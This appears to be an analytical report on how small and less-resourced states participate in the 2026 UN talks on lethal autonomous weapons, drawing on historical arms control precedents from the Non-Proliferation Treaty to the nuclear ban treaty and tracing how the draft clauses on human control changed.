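States can now get the draft easily. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said in March that he would circulate a first draft of the final report well before the last session, according to a United Nations transcript, and he did so on 7 July. The UN disarmament office's page for the meeting (UNODA, 2026) also has two versions of the underlying text, from December and June, and two sets of further suggestions from the chair. Participation was slightly harder for states outside the Convention, about a third of the UN's members. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, notes that the chair usually consulted parties and observers separately between sessions. But those consultations were online,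 so they required no airfare. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* records that the chair also went to New York to brief diplomats and invite them to Geneva.

The two diplomats then need instructions, and their capital may have nobody to write them. Okolo and Raji counted 13 African countries with an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. Those documents cover civilian uses, so they are only indirect evidence, but a government with no AI policy may well have no official who can say what a paragraph on human control would mean for its army.

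Short deadlines add to the disadvantage of small delegations. On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half of talks left, the secretariat emailed a revised draft in the morning and the chair asked for first reactions at 12:30, according to a machine-made transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair had removed a paragraph, which Austria and Brazil said they regretted, and even Switzerland and Britain said they were still studying the text. Large delegations have military lawyers in the room who can give a provisional answer over lunch. A small delegation has to wait for its ministry to open, and when the chair asked for reactions it was 5:30 in the morning in Panama City.

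Some of the questions also need a technical expert. On the last afternoon the chair read out how delegations should understand the phrase "specific group of targets" in the description of autonomous weapons. It covers a particular formation that soldiers have picked out themselves, but not a whole class of targets, such as armoured vehicles, from which the weapon chooses. This distinction could determine whether a weapon fits the description, and a diplomat who also handles trade would struggle to see which of an army's systems it affects. Experts who could explain it are scarce in poorer countries and often leave. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad.

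Even a good expert can't analyse information that is kept secret, and armies withhold data on how their weapons perform while companies withhold their code. At the September session, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the group's report should require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A delegate from a state that buys such weapons might want to know how often they mistake a tractor for a tank. The producer may know, and its government can ask, but the buyer's delegate has to rely on whatever the producing state's delegate chooses to say.

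Someone from the capital also has to travel repeatedly. Following military AI in 2026 meant attending a summit in February, the Expert group in March, the exchanges in June, the Expert group again from 31 August, a preparatory committee the week after, the First Committee in New York in October and the Convention's review conference in November. Each trip requires a ticket, a hotel and often a visa, and takes the ministry's one specialist away from other work. If two meetings clash, the organisers may be unable to move them. UN Geneva warned in its guidance on saving money that it would not consider requests to change the dates of sessions in its 2025 calendar.

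The UN's cash shortage has so far done more harm to services such as interpretation than to the schedule of official meetings. *United Nations Lacks Funds to Ensure Language Accessibility*, in the translation trade publication Slator, put unpaid American dues for 2025 and 2026 at about $2.2 billion. Jefford (2026), in the Geneva newsletter *Daily Brief*, reported that governments protested when the UN limited interpretation at the Human Rights Council. The Council is not a disarmament body, but similar limits in the Expert group would hurt delegates who cannot negotiate in English. The Swiss broadcaster Swissinfo reported that the UN's Geneva office was giving priority to official meetings, so informal ones risked losing out. A UN spokesperson told Swissinfo that, as far as the office knew, no official intergovernmental meeting had been cancelled because of the savings.

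Delegates can also lose their chance to speak when procedural talks take up a meeting or the meeting is cut short. In 2024 the Convention's annual meeting spent several hours in closed-door talks about its rules of procedure. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4* describes Niger's complaint that, as a country affected by the weapons in question, it had hoped to discuss substance. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* says that organisers cut the 2025 meeting from three days to one, and that delegates then skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes. A general debate may be a small state's only chance to put its position on record, while big states can press their views in private at any time.

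When the chair of the Expert group opened the floor on 3 September 2026, the first eleven to speak were Switzerland, Australia, South Korea, Portugal, Austria, Japan, Brazil, Britain, Armenia, France and Canada. None is African or belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement. Singapore, a rich member of the movement, was next on the list. One round on one afternoon cannot represent three years of debate, but this was the first public reaction to the text that the group was about to finish.

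The most important drafting happened later that day. The chair moved the paragraphs on human control, which he called a package, to an informal evening session. This was reasonable, since states are more willing to compromise in private. But UNODA's page has recordings only of the morning and afternoon sessions, so anyone who missed the evening had to ask a colleague about it. A delegate who attended everything would have started at 8:30 a.m. with a workshop by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and stayed into the evening.

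The chair held no formal session on Friday morning. In the afternoon he put text on a screen, "stopped the clock" so that the meeting could officially run past its deadline, and told delegates to return at 19:30. The group's report is dated Friday, 4 September, but the talks ended early on Saturday, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The 2018 session also ran past midnight, ending at 1:15 a.m. The text of the 2026 agreement was still not public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it on Saturday, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

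The substance of the text changed in these last hours. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch lists what was missing from the final version, including references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether a system is predictable and explainable. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes.

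Under the consensus rule, any party could have objected to those cuts, but only if it had someone present who understood them and had authority to speak. A small state that agreed with Austria lost little by being absent, because Austria argued the case anyway. Absence matters more when no larger delegation shares the concern. Armenia had wanted the text to cover the transfer of autonomous weapons and their diversion to other users. On the Thursday, it said the draft did not cover this, and it could only ask that future work do so.

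### Sharing the work

Armenia used the obvious strategy for a small delegation, which is to specialise. Its diplomats could leave most of the text to others and use their few minutes to speak about one subject that mattered to them. That afternoon's events suggest that specialising gets a concern on the record but not necessarily into the document.

Less-resourced states have achieved more by working in groups. In December 2021 Sierra Leone spoke in the Expert group for a "Group of 11", as Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) shows. In 2023, 14 states, including Sierra Leone, Nigeria, Panama and the Philippines, submitted a complete draft protocol, which few of them would have attempted alone. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 parties that were ready to move to negotiations. One of them was Nauru; when Hugo and Egeland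 compared the two economies, India's was almost 23,000 times the size of Nauru's. By the end of the September 2026 session, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate, according to a Stop Killer Robots count cited by Human Rights Watch.

Joint statements work because states can join them with little effort, but for the same reason they prove little about each member. Nauru's name on Brazil's list shows that Nauru agreed, though it probably did not shape the wording much. Speaking as a group also works only while the members agree, so a state whose interests differ on one paragraph has to speak for itself.

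Chairing gives a small state more power over a text than any other role. In the Expert group, the chair proposed the working text, decided which paragraphs to delete, chose what to discuss in private and read out how states should understand disputed phrases. He had the help of his own team, the Convention's support staff and several "friends of the chair". A ministry with two people on disarmament would struggle to match that for three years. Lower-income countries do take on shorter jobs. Uganda's Arthur Kafeero presided over the 31-minute meeting in 2025, after accepting the nomination on the understanding that it would be short, and Peru's ambassador chaired the review conference's committee on autonomous weapons. A chair also has to look neutral, so a state that takes the role is less free to fight for its own position.

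### Tickets and training

The Weapons Convention has had a sponsorship programme for delegates' travel since 2006. *Briefing for UN General Assembly First Committee on disarmament and development*, by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, recommends more sponsorship, along with training, and asks organisers to consider the length and location of meetings. This last suggestion may be the most useful. Sponsorship can bring a delegate to Geneva for a week, but someone still has to read the drafts beforehand, and a delegate who flew home on the evening of 4 September would have missed the end of the meeting. The much higher turnout of small economies in New York suggests that having a diplomat who lives in the city increases attendance more than paying for travel does, though Hugo and Egeland did not test sponsorship directly.

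Training reaches more people. UNIDIR runs a yearly course for diplomats newly arrived in Geneva. Its *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) says that 47 diplomats from 44 states and delegations took the course in 2025. A five-month course on the Biological Weapons Convention had 25 participants, mostly from developing countries, and included a week in Geneva with a simulation exercise. An older UN fellowship has trained more than 1,100 officials from 172 states since 1979, according to the United Nations (2024). That is about six officials per state in 45 years, and some of them must have retired or changed jobs.

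The Geneva course also favours states that already have diplomats there, because a state with no mission in Geneva has no newly arrived diplomat to enrol. UNIDIR's *Disarmament Orientation Course* (2025) reports that 28% of participants in 2025 came from the UN's group of Western European and other states, which has about 15% of the UN's members. Africa has 28% of the members but supplied 19% of the participants, or about nine people.

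Whether any of this training and outreach changes negotiations is unclear. UNIDIR reports how many people took its courses, attended its events and downloaded its papers, along with praise from those it briefed. It doesn't report whether the diplomats it trained later spoke more often or got wording into a text. Someone could check by comparing the same delegations before and after training, since many meetings have lists of participants and speakers. Until then, the case for training rests mostly on common sense, which is a fair reason to keep funding it but not to expect much from training nine people a year.

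Sharing experts should allow a small number of specialists to help more states. UNIDIR already gives each of the UN's regional groups a quarterly briefing, and it held regional consultations before the February 2026 summit on military AI. One specialist can explain a draft to dozens of missions in a morning, but cannot tell each mission what its country's interests are or attend the evening session on its behalf.

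### Who pays for the help

A delegation that relies on outsiders for its briefing may adopt their opinions. Those outsiders include funders and campaigners, and in this field the two groups overlap. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway paid for Hugo and Egeland's study, and Norway's foreign ministry funded Article 36 to map participation. All four governments joined the 42-party statement on autonomous weapons, so they have an interest in showing that the absent states are the ones likely to agree with them. The counts come from official lists that anyone can check, so bias is less of a concern in the numbers than in the remedies people draw from them.

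UNIDIR depends on voluntary contributions, which came from 44 donors in 2025, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Having so many donors makes it hard for one government to dictate what the institute teaches, though having all five among them could also make it reluctant to offend any of the five. UNIDIR sometimes takes positions alongside governments. For example, it submitted a joint paper with 24 states on women, peace and security to a preparatory meeting of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

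Campaigners are more open about what they want. Before the last Expert group session, Stop Killer Robots sent out a briefing that urged states to start negotiations and included the timetable and procedures for the rest of 2026, which a two-person mission would have found useful. During earlier UN talks on nuclear disarmament, Article 36's *UN nuclear talks* also combined sound advice with an attempt to change the final report. It advised governments that had signed a pledge on the subject to speak up more, because speaking patterns would affect how the report described the discussion.

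There is less evidence that such help changes what governments think. The Non-Aligned Movement has its own position in favour of a binding treaty, so a member that repeats the campaign's arguments may simply agree with them. Small and poor states also depart from the campaign's line. Fiji abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, and Burundi voted against the one in 2025. They may have acted for their own reasons or under the influence of a different patron. Powerful governments can offer aid, arms and trade, which are worth much more to a poor country than briefing papers and lunchtime events.

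## When have weaker states changed arms control treaties before?

Weaker states have changed arms control treaties despite such pressure, though their influence has varied across the four stages. The best-documented case is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote it to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and late in the talks they found they were short of votes.

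### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland, a small state, put nuclear non-proliferation on the agenda. It began asking the UN General Assembly for a treaty in 1958, and in 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for one. The drafting took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. Eight of the committee's members belonged to neither military bloc: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. Diplomats called them the non-aligned eight, although Brazil, Mexico and Sweden never joined the Non-Aligned Movement.

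The co-chairs presented a draft on 24 August 1967. Its first two articles barred nuclear powers from handing over nuclear weapons and all other states from acquiring them. Those articles had been so hard to agree on that neither co-chair would reopen them. The rest of the draft drew an "avalanche of amendments," according to a declassified internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which led the American side of the talks.

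| Demand | Who pressed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A duty on nuclear powers to share peaceful nuclear technology | Mexico | Article IV: states able to help "cooperate" in doing so |
| Access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions | Mexico | Article V, which has hardly mattered since |
| An obligation to negotiate disarmament | Mexico, then Sweden | Article VI, in weaker words than Mexico proposed |
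| The right to set up regional nuclear-free zones | Mexico | Article VII |
| Review conferences every five years if most parties want them | Sweden | Accepted |
| A right for all states to develop peaceful nuclear explosives | Brazil, India | Refused |
| Specific disarmament steps in the treaty | Burma, India | Refused |
| Compulsory inspection of the nuclear powers' civilian plants | India, Sweden | Refused, though the United States and Britain offered some inspection voluntarily |
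| A promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them | Most of the eight | Left out; a Security Council resolution added nothing to existing duties |

Mexico did best, partly because it had already drafted treaty articles. Its ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, told the committee in September 1967 that the draft did not balance the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear powers. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018), a collection of declassified telegrams from the National Security Archive in Washington, shows that American officials wanted to keep disarmament in the preamble, where it would have less legal force. The Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, thought an article on disarmament would do no harm because the two countries would be "negotiating here for many years" anyway.

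The Mexican article called for negotiations "with all speed and perseverance" on a list of measures, including an end to nuclear tests and the destruction of stockpiles. The American delegation objected to "all speed" because other states might later use it to accuse the nuclear powers of failing. Both the phrase and the list were dropped. In February 1968 the Swedish delegate, Alva Myrdal, complained that the obligation had become weak. She secured the addition of the word "nuclear" before "disarmament", the phrase "at an early date", and a mention of a test ban in the preamble. The State Department accepted her changes mainly to gain support from non-aligned states.

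On 13 May 1968 American and Soviet diplomats counted only 60 to 80 reliable votes for the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 124-member UN General Assembly. They decided to offer what the American arms control agency's history calls "cosmetic changes". Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum for Presidential Approval* (1968) records that Mexico's president had told his delegation to seek amendments that would widen support. The Americans tried to prevent these, fearing that one amendment would invite dozens. They only partly succeeded, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. Mexico agreed not to submit its amendments formally, and in return the American and Soviet co-chairs revised the articles on peaceful nuclear technology and peaceful nuclear explosions and added a reference to the UN Charter's rules on the use of force.

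The revised resolution attracted 20 more co-sponsors, 13 of them Latin American, and passed on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including Brazil and India. *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* (1968) noted that Argentina and Brazil would not support a treaty that banned peaceful nuclear explosions.

The treaty's text largely supports the American agency's account, though the agency had reason to play down its own concessions. States outside the blocs added or reworked four articles but did not change the superpowers' division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The effect of those articles on states' conduct is harder to find. Burr puts American and Russian arsenals at 85% below Cold War levels, but the two countries negotiated those cuts with each other, and the telegrams cannot show that Article VI contributed to them. Article VI did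 give non-nuclear states a legal basis for complaint, which they have used at every review conference since, including the one that failed in May 2026. Article IV lost some of its value after India's nuclear test in 1974, when the United States and other suppliers tightened controls on technology that can produce bomb material.

### A regional ban in Latin America

While the superpowers were still arguing over their draft, Latin American governments finished their own treaty. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in Mexico City on 14 February 1967, bans nuclear weapons from the region. Its main architect was the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles, who later shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Myrdal. Twenty years after the treaty opened, García Robles noted in *La esencia del Tratado de la Proscripción de las Armas Nucleares* that it was the first of its kind to cover inhabited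 land. Earlier agreements had dealt with Antarctica and outer space.

The Latin American states could bind only themselves, so they added two protocols to the treaty for outside states. In Protocol I, states that control territory in the zone (Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States) agree to keep that territory free of nuclear weapons. In Protocol II, nuclear powers promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's parties.

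The United States had no vote on the text but still influenced it. It blocked a Venezuelan proposal to stop ships and aircraft from carrying nuclear weapons through the zone, so the treaty lets each country decide whether to allow transit through its own territory. This gap mattered in the 1982 Falklands War, when some British warships carried nuclear depth charges to the South Atlantic. Britain's defence ministry admitted this in 2003 but maintained that Britain had not broken the treaty.

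Mexico and Brazil also disagreed about when the treaty should take effect. Brazil wanted every Latin American state to ratify first, while Mexico wanted it to bind each state as soon as that state accepted it. They compromised by keeping Brazil's conditions and letting any state waive them for itself. The treaty was therefore in force for much of the region by the end of the 1960s, even though Argentina, Brazil and Chile did not fully join until 1994 and Cuba not until 2002.

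The nuclear powers took longer to sign, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to have helped secure their signatures. At the end of 1967, the American arms control agency recommended signing Protocol II. Its director proposed waiting to seek Senate approval unless the government needed to win support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vice President Humphrey signed on 1 April 1968, about three weeks before the General Assembly resumed its debate on that treaty. American officials clearly had both treaties in mind, though the timing doesn't prove a trade. Humphrey also qualified the American promise with a statement that an armed attack by a party with a nuclear power's help would be incompatible with the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

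All five nuclear powers of the time eventually joined Protocol II. For Protocol I, NTI gives ratification dates of 1969 for Britain, 1971 for the Netherlands, 1981 for the United States and 1992 for France. Tlatelolco is the strongest precedent, because Latin American states set the agenda, wrote most of the text and got nuclear powers to accept a new legal duty. But those powers gave up little by accepting it, since none of them had much use for nuclear weapons in Latin America.

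### The test ban and its 44 vetoes

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, and non-aligned states kept the demand on the agenda for the next forty years. Their best opportunity to press it came in 1995, when the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide, after 25 years, whether to extend the treaty. The nuclear powers wanted it to last indefinitely. The other parties agreed as part of a package that included a commitment to finish negotiating a test ban by the end of 1996. South Africa, which had recently destroyed its own nuclear weapons, helped to design the package.

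Negotiators drafted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus. India, which had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, wanted the nuclear powers to commit to eliminating their arsenals by a fixed date. They refused, and in August 1996 India blocked the text. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Only Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against it.

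This got round India's veto on adopting the treaty, but India could still stop it from taking effect. Under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states, including India, have all ratified it. The drafters named the states that had taken part in the Geneva conference's 1996 session and that the International Atomic Energy Agency listed as having nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia insisted on such a clause because they did not want to give up testing while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to test. India objected that other countries were trying to force it into a treaty it had rejected.

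Each of the 44 can therefore keep the treaty out of force indefinitely. By 2025, 178 states had ratified, but the treaty still lacked ratifications from nine of the 44. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed without ratifying. India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed, and Russia had revoked its ratification in 2023. A clause like Tlatelolco's, which let willing states go ahead without the others, would have put the treaty into force years ago, but it would not have bound those nine.

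States have nevertheless mostly behaved as if the ban applied. From the treaty's opening for signature to the end of 2025, the only states to announce nuclear explosions were India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, which tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The treaty probably contributed by making tests politically damaging, and its monitoring stations make them hard to hide. But the established nuclear powers also had less need to test, because they had data from about 2,000 earlier tests and could use computer simulations. Non-aligned states got the ban they had asked for, but India, which had asked first, refused to sign the treaty because it set no deadline for disarmament.

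### Leaving the consensus forum

Canada and Norway avoided this problem with landmines and cluster munitions by negotiating only with states that wanted a ban. In May 1996 the parties to the Weapons Convention, who needed consensus, agreed only to tighter limits on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria already had a draft treaty, and negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority settle disputes.

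At the 1997 Oslo negotiations on the Mine Ban Treaty, the United States asked for several changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula. The other governments refused, and 122 states signed the treaty that December without the United States. The treaty needed only 40 ratifications, from any states, to enter into force, which it did in March 1999.

Austria, Canada and Norway did much of the drafting and organising for the landmine treaty, although it is often described as a triumph of small states. African governments mattered mainly because there were many of them and they held firm. They backed a total ban at a conference near Johannesburg in May 1997, and a South African diplomat, Jacob Selebi, chaired the Oslo talks. This made it harder to dismiss the ban as a project of rich countries that had no need for mines.

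The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, came about the same way ten years later. When the Weapons Convention's parties failed in 2006 to agree on a mandate for a ban, Norway started separate talks, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Laos and Lebanon, where unexploded bomblets still kill people, and a large group of African states pressed for a ban without exceptions for particular models. During the Dublin conference, Britain gave up two types it had hoped to keep. But allies of the United States, which did not attend, protected its main interest by securing an article that lets parties take part in joint operations with countries that still use the weapons.

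In 2011 the United States and other large producers tried to get a weaker agreement on cluster munitions through the Weapons Convention. About 50 states refused to accept it, which blocked it because the forum decides by consensus. A veto can therefore also help states that want a strict rule, once they have that rule in another treaty.

Both treaties changed what their members do. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The ban campaign's own researchers recorded a fall in casualties from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, but the number had risen above 6,000 again by 2024. These totals include casualties from other explosive remnants of war.

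The effect on non-members is weaker and less stable. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines has almost stopped. The United States has barely used these mines since 1991, and its last producer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016. But the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, and Russia has used both there on a large scale. US restraint lasted while the country was fighting wars in which it did not need these weapons.

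The war in Ukraine has led some states to leave treaties that ban weapons. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it. Ukraine told the UN in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the landmine treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a state at war complete a withdrawal. The landmine treaty still has about 160 parties. The departures show that when the main military powers stay out of a ban, the states that border them are the most likely to leave it.

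### The nuclear ban treaty

The states campaigning to ban nuclear weapons went ahead without any nuclear-armed state. Austria, Mexico and Norway hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people. The General Assembly then voted to open negotiations, and 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021 and bans developing, testing, producing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, explained in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026).

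Developing countries had real influence on the text of the nuclear ban treaty, partly against the wishes of their own allies. Some Western governments and campaigners wanted to ban all uses of nuclear technology. Futter and Samuel argue in *Accommodating Nutopia* that without protection for peaceful nuclear energy, the treaty would have been impossible, because many disarmament supporters in the Global South and the Non-Aligned Movement would have rejected it. This shows that the less powerful members of a coalition can change what it asks for, which is easier than changing what its opponents do.

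The treaty has 75 parties, well short of the 122 states that voted for it. Another 26 signatories and 46 observers attended its first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). Japan and the members of NATO did not send observers, according to a Japanese-language report by Jiji Press. The parties adopted a declaration that rejects nuclear deterrence as a "fallacy", according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. The declaration also warns about AI in nuclear command systems and calls on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control.

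The conference's practical result was a UN-managed programme that will match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with governments and organisations that offer money or other help. The parties found it harder to agree on a trust fund for victims and for cleaning up test sites. *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026), a brief by the British think tank BASIC, had urged them in May to prioritise this part of the treaty and warned against more open-ended discussion. The parties postponed the fund and set up a special committee to work on it. The absence of the nuclear powers directly weakens this work, because the states that carried out the tests are not paying for it.

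Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had nonetheless influenced nuclear powers. Britain opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before the conference, and France expanded its compensation law for test victims the following week. Parke said her group knew the issue was key for the conference. The timing suggests a link, but veterans and islanders in both countries had campaigned for years, and she offered no evidence that either government acted because of the conference. Neither step limits nuclear weapons. The treaty has had no visible effect on the conduct it prohibits, and the conference expressed alarm that nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals.

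### What the successes had in common

Four conditions recur in the cases where weaker states got much of what they wanted: powerful states needed something from them, they had a draft text ready early, they had a way around the veto, and the weapon had limited military value to the states giving it up. Six treaties are a small sample, and in all six cases states at least agreed on a text, so these conditions suggest what helps but don't guarantee success. The test ban treaty, for example, met most of them and is still not in force.

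The United States and the Soviet Union made concessions in 1968 because a non-proliferation treaty that few countries signed would have been worthless. Countries that make autonomous weapons do not need wide participation in the same way, because a Russian or American drone works equally well whether or not Nigeria has signed a treaty. They need other countries' help only to keep these weapons away from armed groups, and they need it mainly from other producers, such as Türkiye. Nuclear-armed states can put AI into their command systems without technical help from others. They do want non-nuclear states to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a state that threatened to leave would also endanger itself, because its neighbours might follow.

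Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons are as well prepared as Mexico or Austria was. They have had a draft protocol since 2023, and the expert group has since produced a detailed text. There is much less to build on for nuclear command. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution and the nuclear ban conference's declaration both call for human control, but someone would still have to specify what software may do as information passes from a radar station to a president, and how outsiders could check compliance.

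States can get around the veto for both autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command. In October 2026, 163 states supported negotiations on autonomous weapons, more than the 158 that adopted the test ban in 1996, so supporters have enough votes in the General Assembly. If they wrote a separate treaty, they would do better to let it enter into force after any 40 ratifications, like the landmine treaty, than to require ratification by 44 named states, like the test ban. Getting around the veto would achieve less for AI in nuclear command, because all nine nuclear-armed states could refuse to join, as they have with the nuclear ban.

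Autonomous weapons differ most from the precedents in their military value. Rich armies could replace anti-personnel mines with other weapons, yet Finland and Poland still wanted theirs back once they felt threatened. Autonomous weapons are becoming more useful. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can finish an attack without the link can still reach its target. A ban that covered only weapons that select and attack people, and not those that attack tanks or incoming missiles, would require armies to give up less. In nuclear command, too, some uses of AI would be easier to give up than others. Letting software decide to launch has little appeal even to nuclear powers, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep that decision. Nuclear-armed states will be much less willing to give up using AI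 to interpret early-warning data, because it might give a leader a few more minutes to think.

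## How far have they shaped the talks on autonomous weapons?

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2013, which is long enough to trace a coalition's influence from the first speeches to an agreed text. Non-aligned and less-resourced states did much to start the talks, and in 2023 some of them submitted a complete draft treaty. The outline of what they wanted has survived, but the United States and Russia have had more effect on the wording and pace.

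### How the subject reached Geneva

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, asked governments to declare moratoria on weapons that choose their own targets. In the debate that followed, Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban, soon followed by Cuba, Ecuador and Egypt. But France had the most influence on the choice of forum. It chaired the Weapons Convention's annual meeting that November and proposed taking up the subject there. The parties let the chair convene an informal meeting of experts, but only "to discuss the questions" the technology raised. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the parties set up the Expert group.

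By August 2020, campaigners had listed 30 states that wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. Austria and the Holy See were the only European ones. China was also on the list, but it wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, not their development. The Non-Aligned Movement had asked for a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations in a paper that Venezuela submitted in 2018.

The political scientist Ingvild Bode found in *Norm-making and the Global South* (2019) that developing countries were actively helping to make a norm on these weapons rather than waiting to receive one. The list of states calling for a ban supports this finding for agenda-setting. But when Bode wrote, the Expert group had agreed on little more than a page of principles, so there was no detailed text on which to test these states' influence.

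Amandeep Singh Gill, the ambassador of India, a non-aligned state, chaired the Expert group in 2017 and 2018, when it agreed on ten of what became eleven guiding principles. The principles affirm that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, but they prohibit nothing. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, India said that the group's new text would "build upon and concretize" the principles. India therefore helped set the terms of the debate, though not the terms the Movement had requested.

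From 2023, regional meetings brought in governments that had rarely spoken in Geneva. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023 and called for urgent negotiation of a binding treaty. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) issued a similar declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September, and West African governments followed in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. These meetings gave small foreign ministries a position that they shared with their neighbours.

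Later events suggest that the meetings mattered. Within three months of the Belén meeting, nine Latin American states were among the sponsors of the draft treaty. Trinidad and Tobago was outside the Weapons Convention when it hosted the CARICOM meeting but has since joined (ICRC, 2025). The effect took longer to appear in Africa, where states endorsed negotiations as a group only in March 2026, almost two years after the Freetown meeting. By then, many other people had also been lobbying them.

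### Three clauses, from 2023 to 2026

Fourteen states tabled the draft treaty in May 2023. They called it Protocol VI because the Convention already had five protocols. Nine of the sponsors were Latin American, and the others were Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. The expert group did not negotiate from their draft. In 2024 its new chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", which he described as a synthesis of states' proposals and positions and revised between sessions. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years and in September 2026 adopted the final version as a "set of elements of an instrument".

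Three clauses give a fair idea of what happened to the sponsors' wording on the way.

| Clause | Draft Protocol VI, 2023 | Chair's rolling text, 2025 | Adopted elements, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Meaningful human control" | "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Two-part scheme | Prohibit some systems and regulate the rest, as treaty duties | Same scheme, legal status left open | Same scheme, with weaker prohibitions |
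| The word "lethal" | Left out | Included | Included, but what a system can do decides whether it is covered |

The sponsors' wording fared worst on human control. "Meaningful human control" was the campaigners' phrase, and many developing countries had adopted it. The American military's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The chair's compromise combined judgment and control. In 2025 the United States objected that the combined phrase was new and that existing law did not require it, and opposed treating judgment and control "in a single package", as Varella reported.

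The final text keeps both nouns but reverses their order, so that "human" now describes only the judgment. This could have left open the possibility that a machine exercises the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but told the group that it could accept the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy noted that humans may do so "directly or indirectly".

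The elements state that control and human judgment are needed to comply with the law, a premise the United States disputed in 2025. But they leave out much of the detail a commander would need to exercise that control. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a human authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets, and the Red Cross committee said that the report mostly restated general rules without turning them into operational guidance. The text therefore requires human control but leaves each army a lot of room to decide what counts as control. Russia wanted this, and told the other parties that states should choose the forms and methods of control themselves.

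The two-part scheme did better, though several parties share the credit. The Non-Aligned Movement asked for prohibitions and regulations in 2018, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a detailed version in 2021, and a group of European states proposed another in 2022. By the September 2026 meeting, France and Spain both regarded the scheme as an agreed part of the structure, but Cuba disagreed, saying the text did not reflect it.

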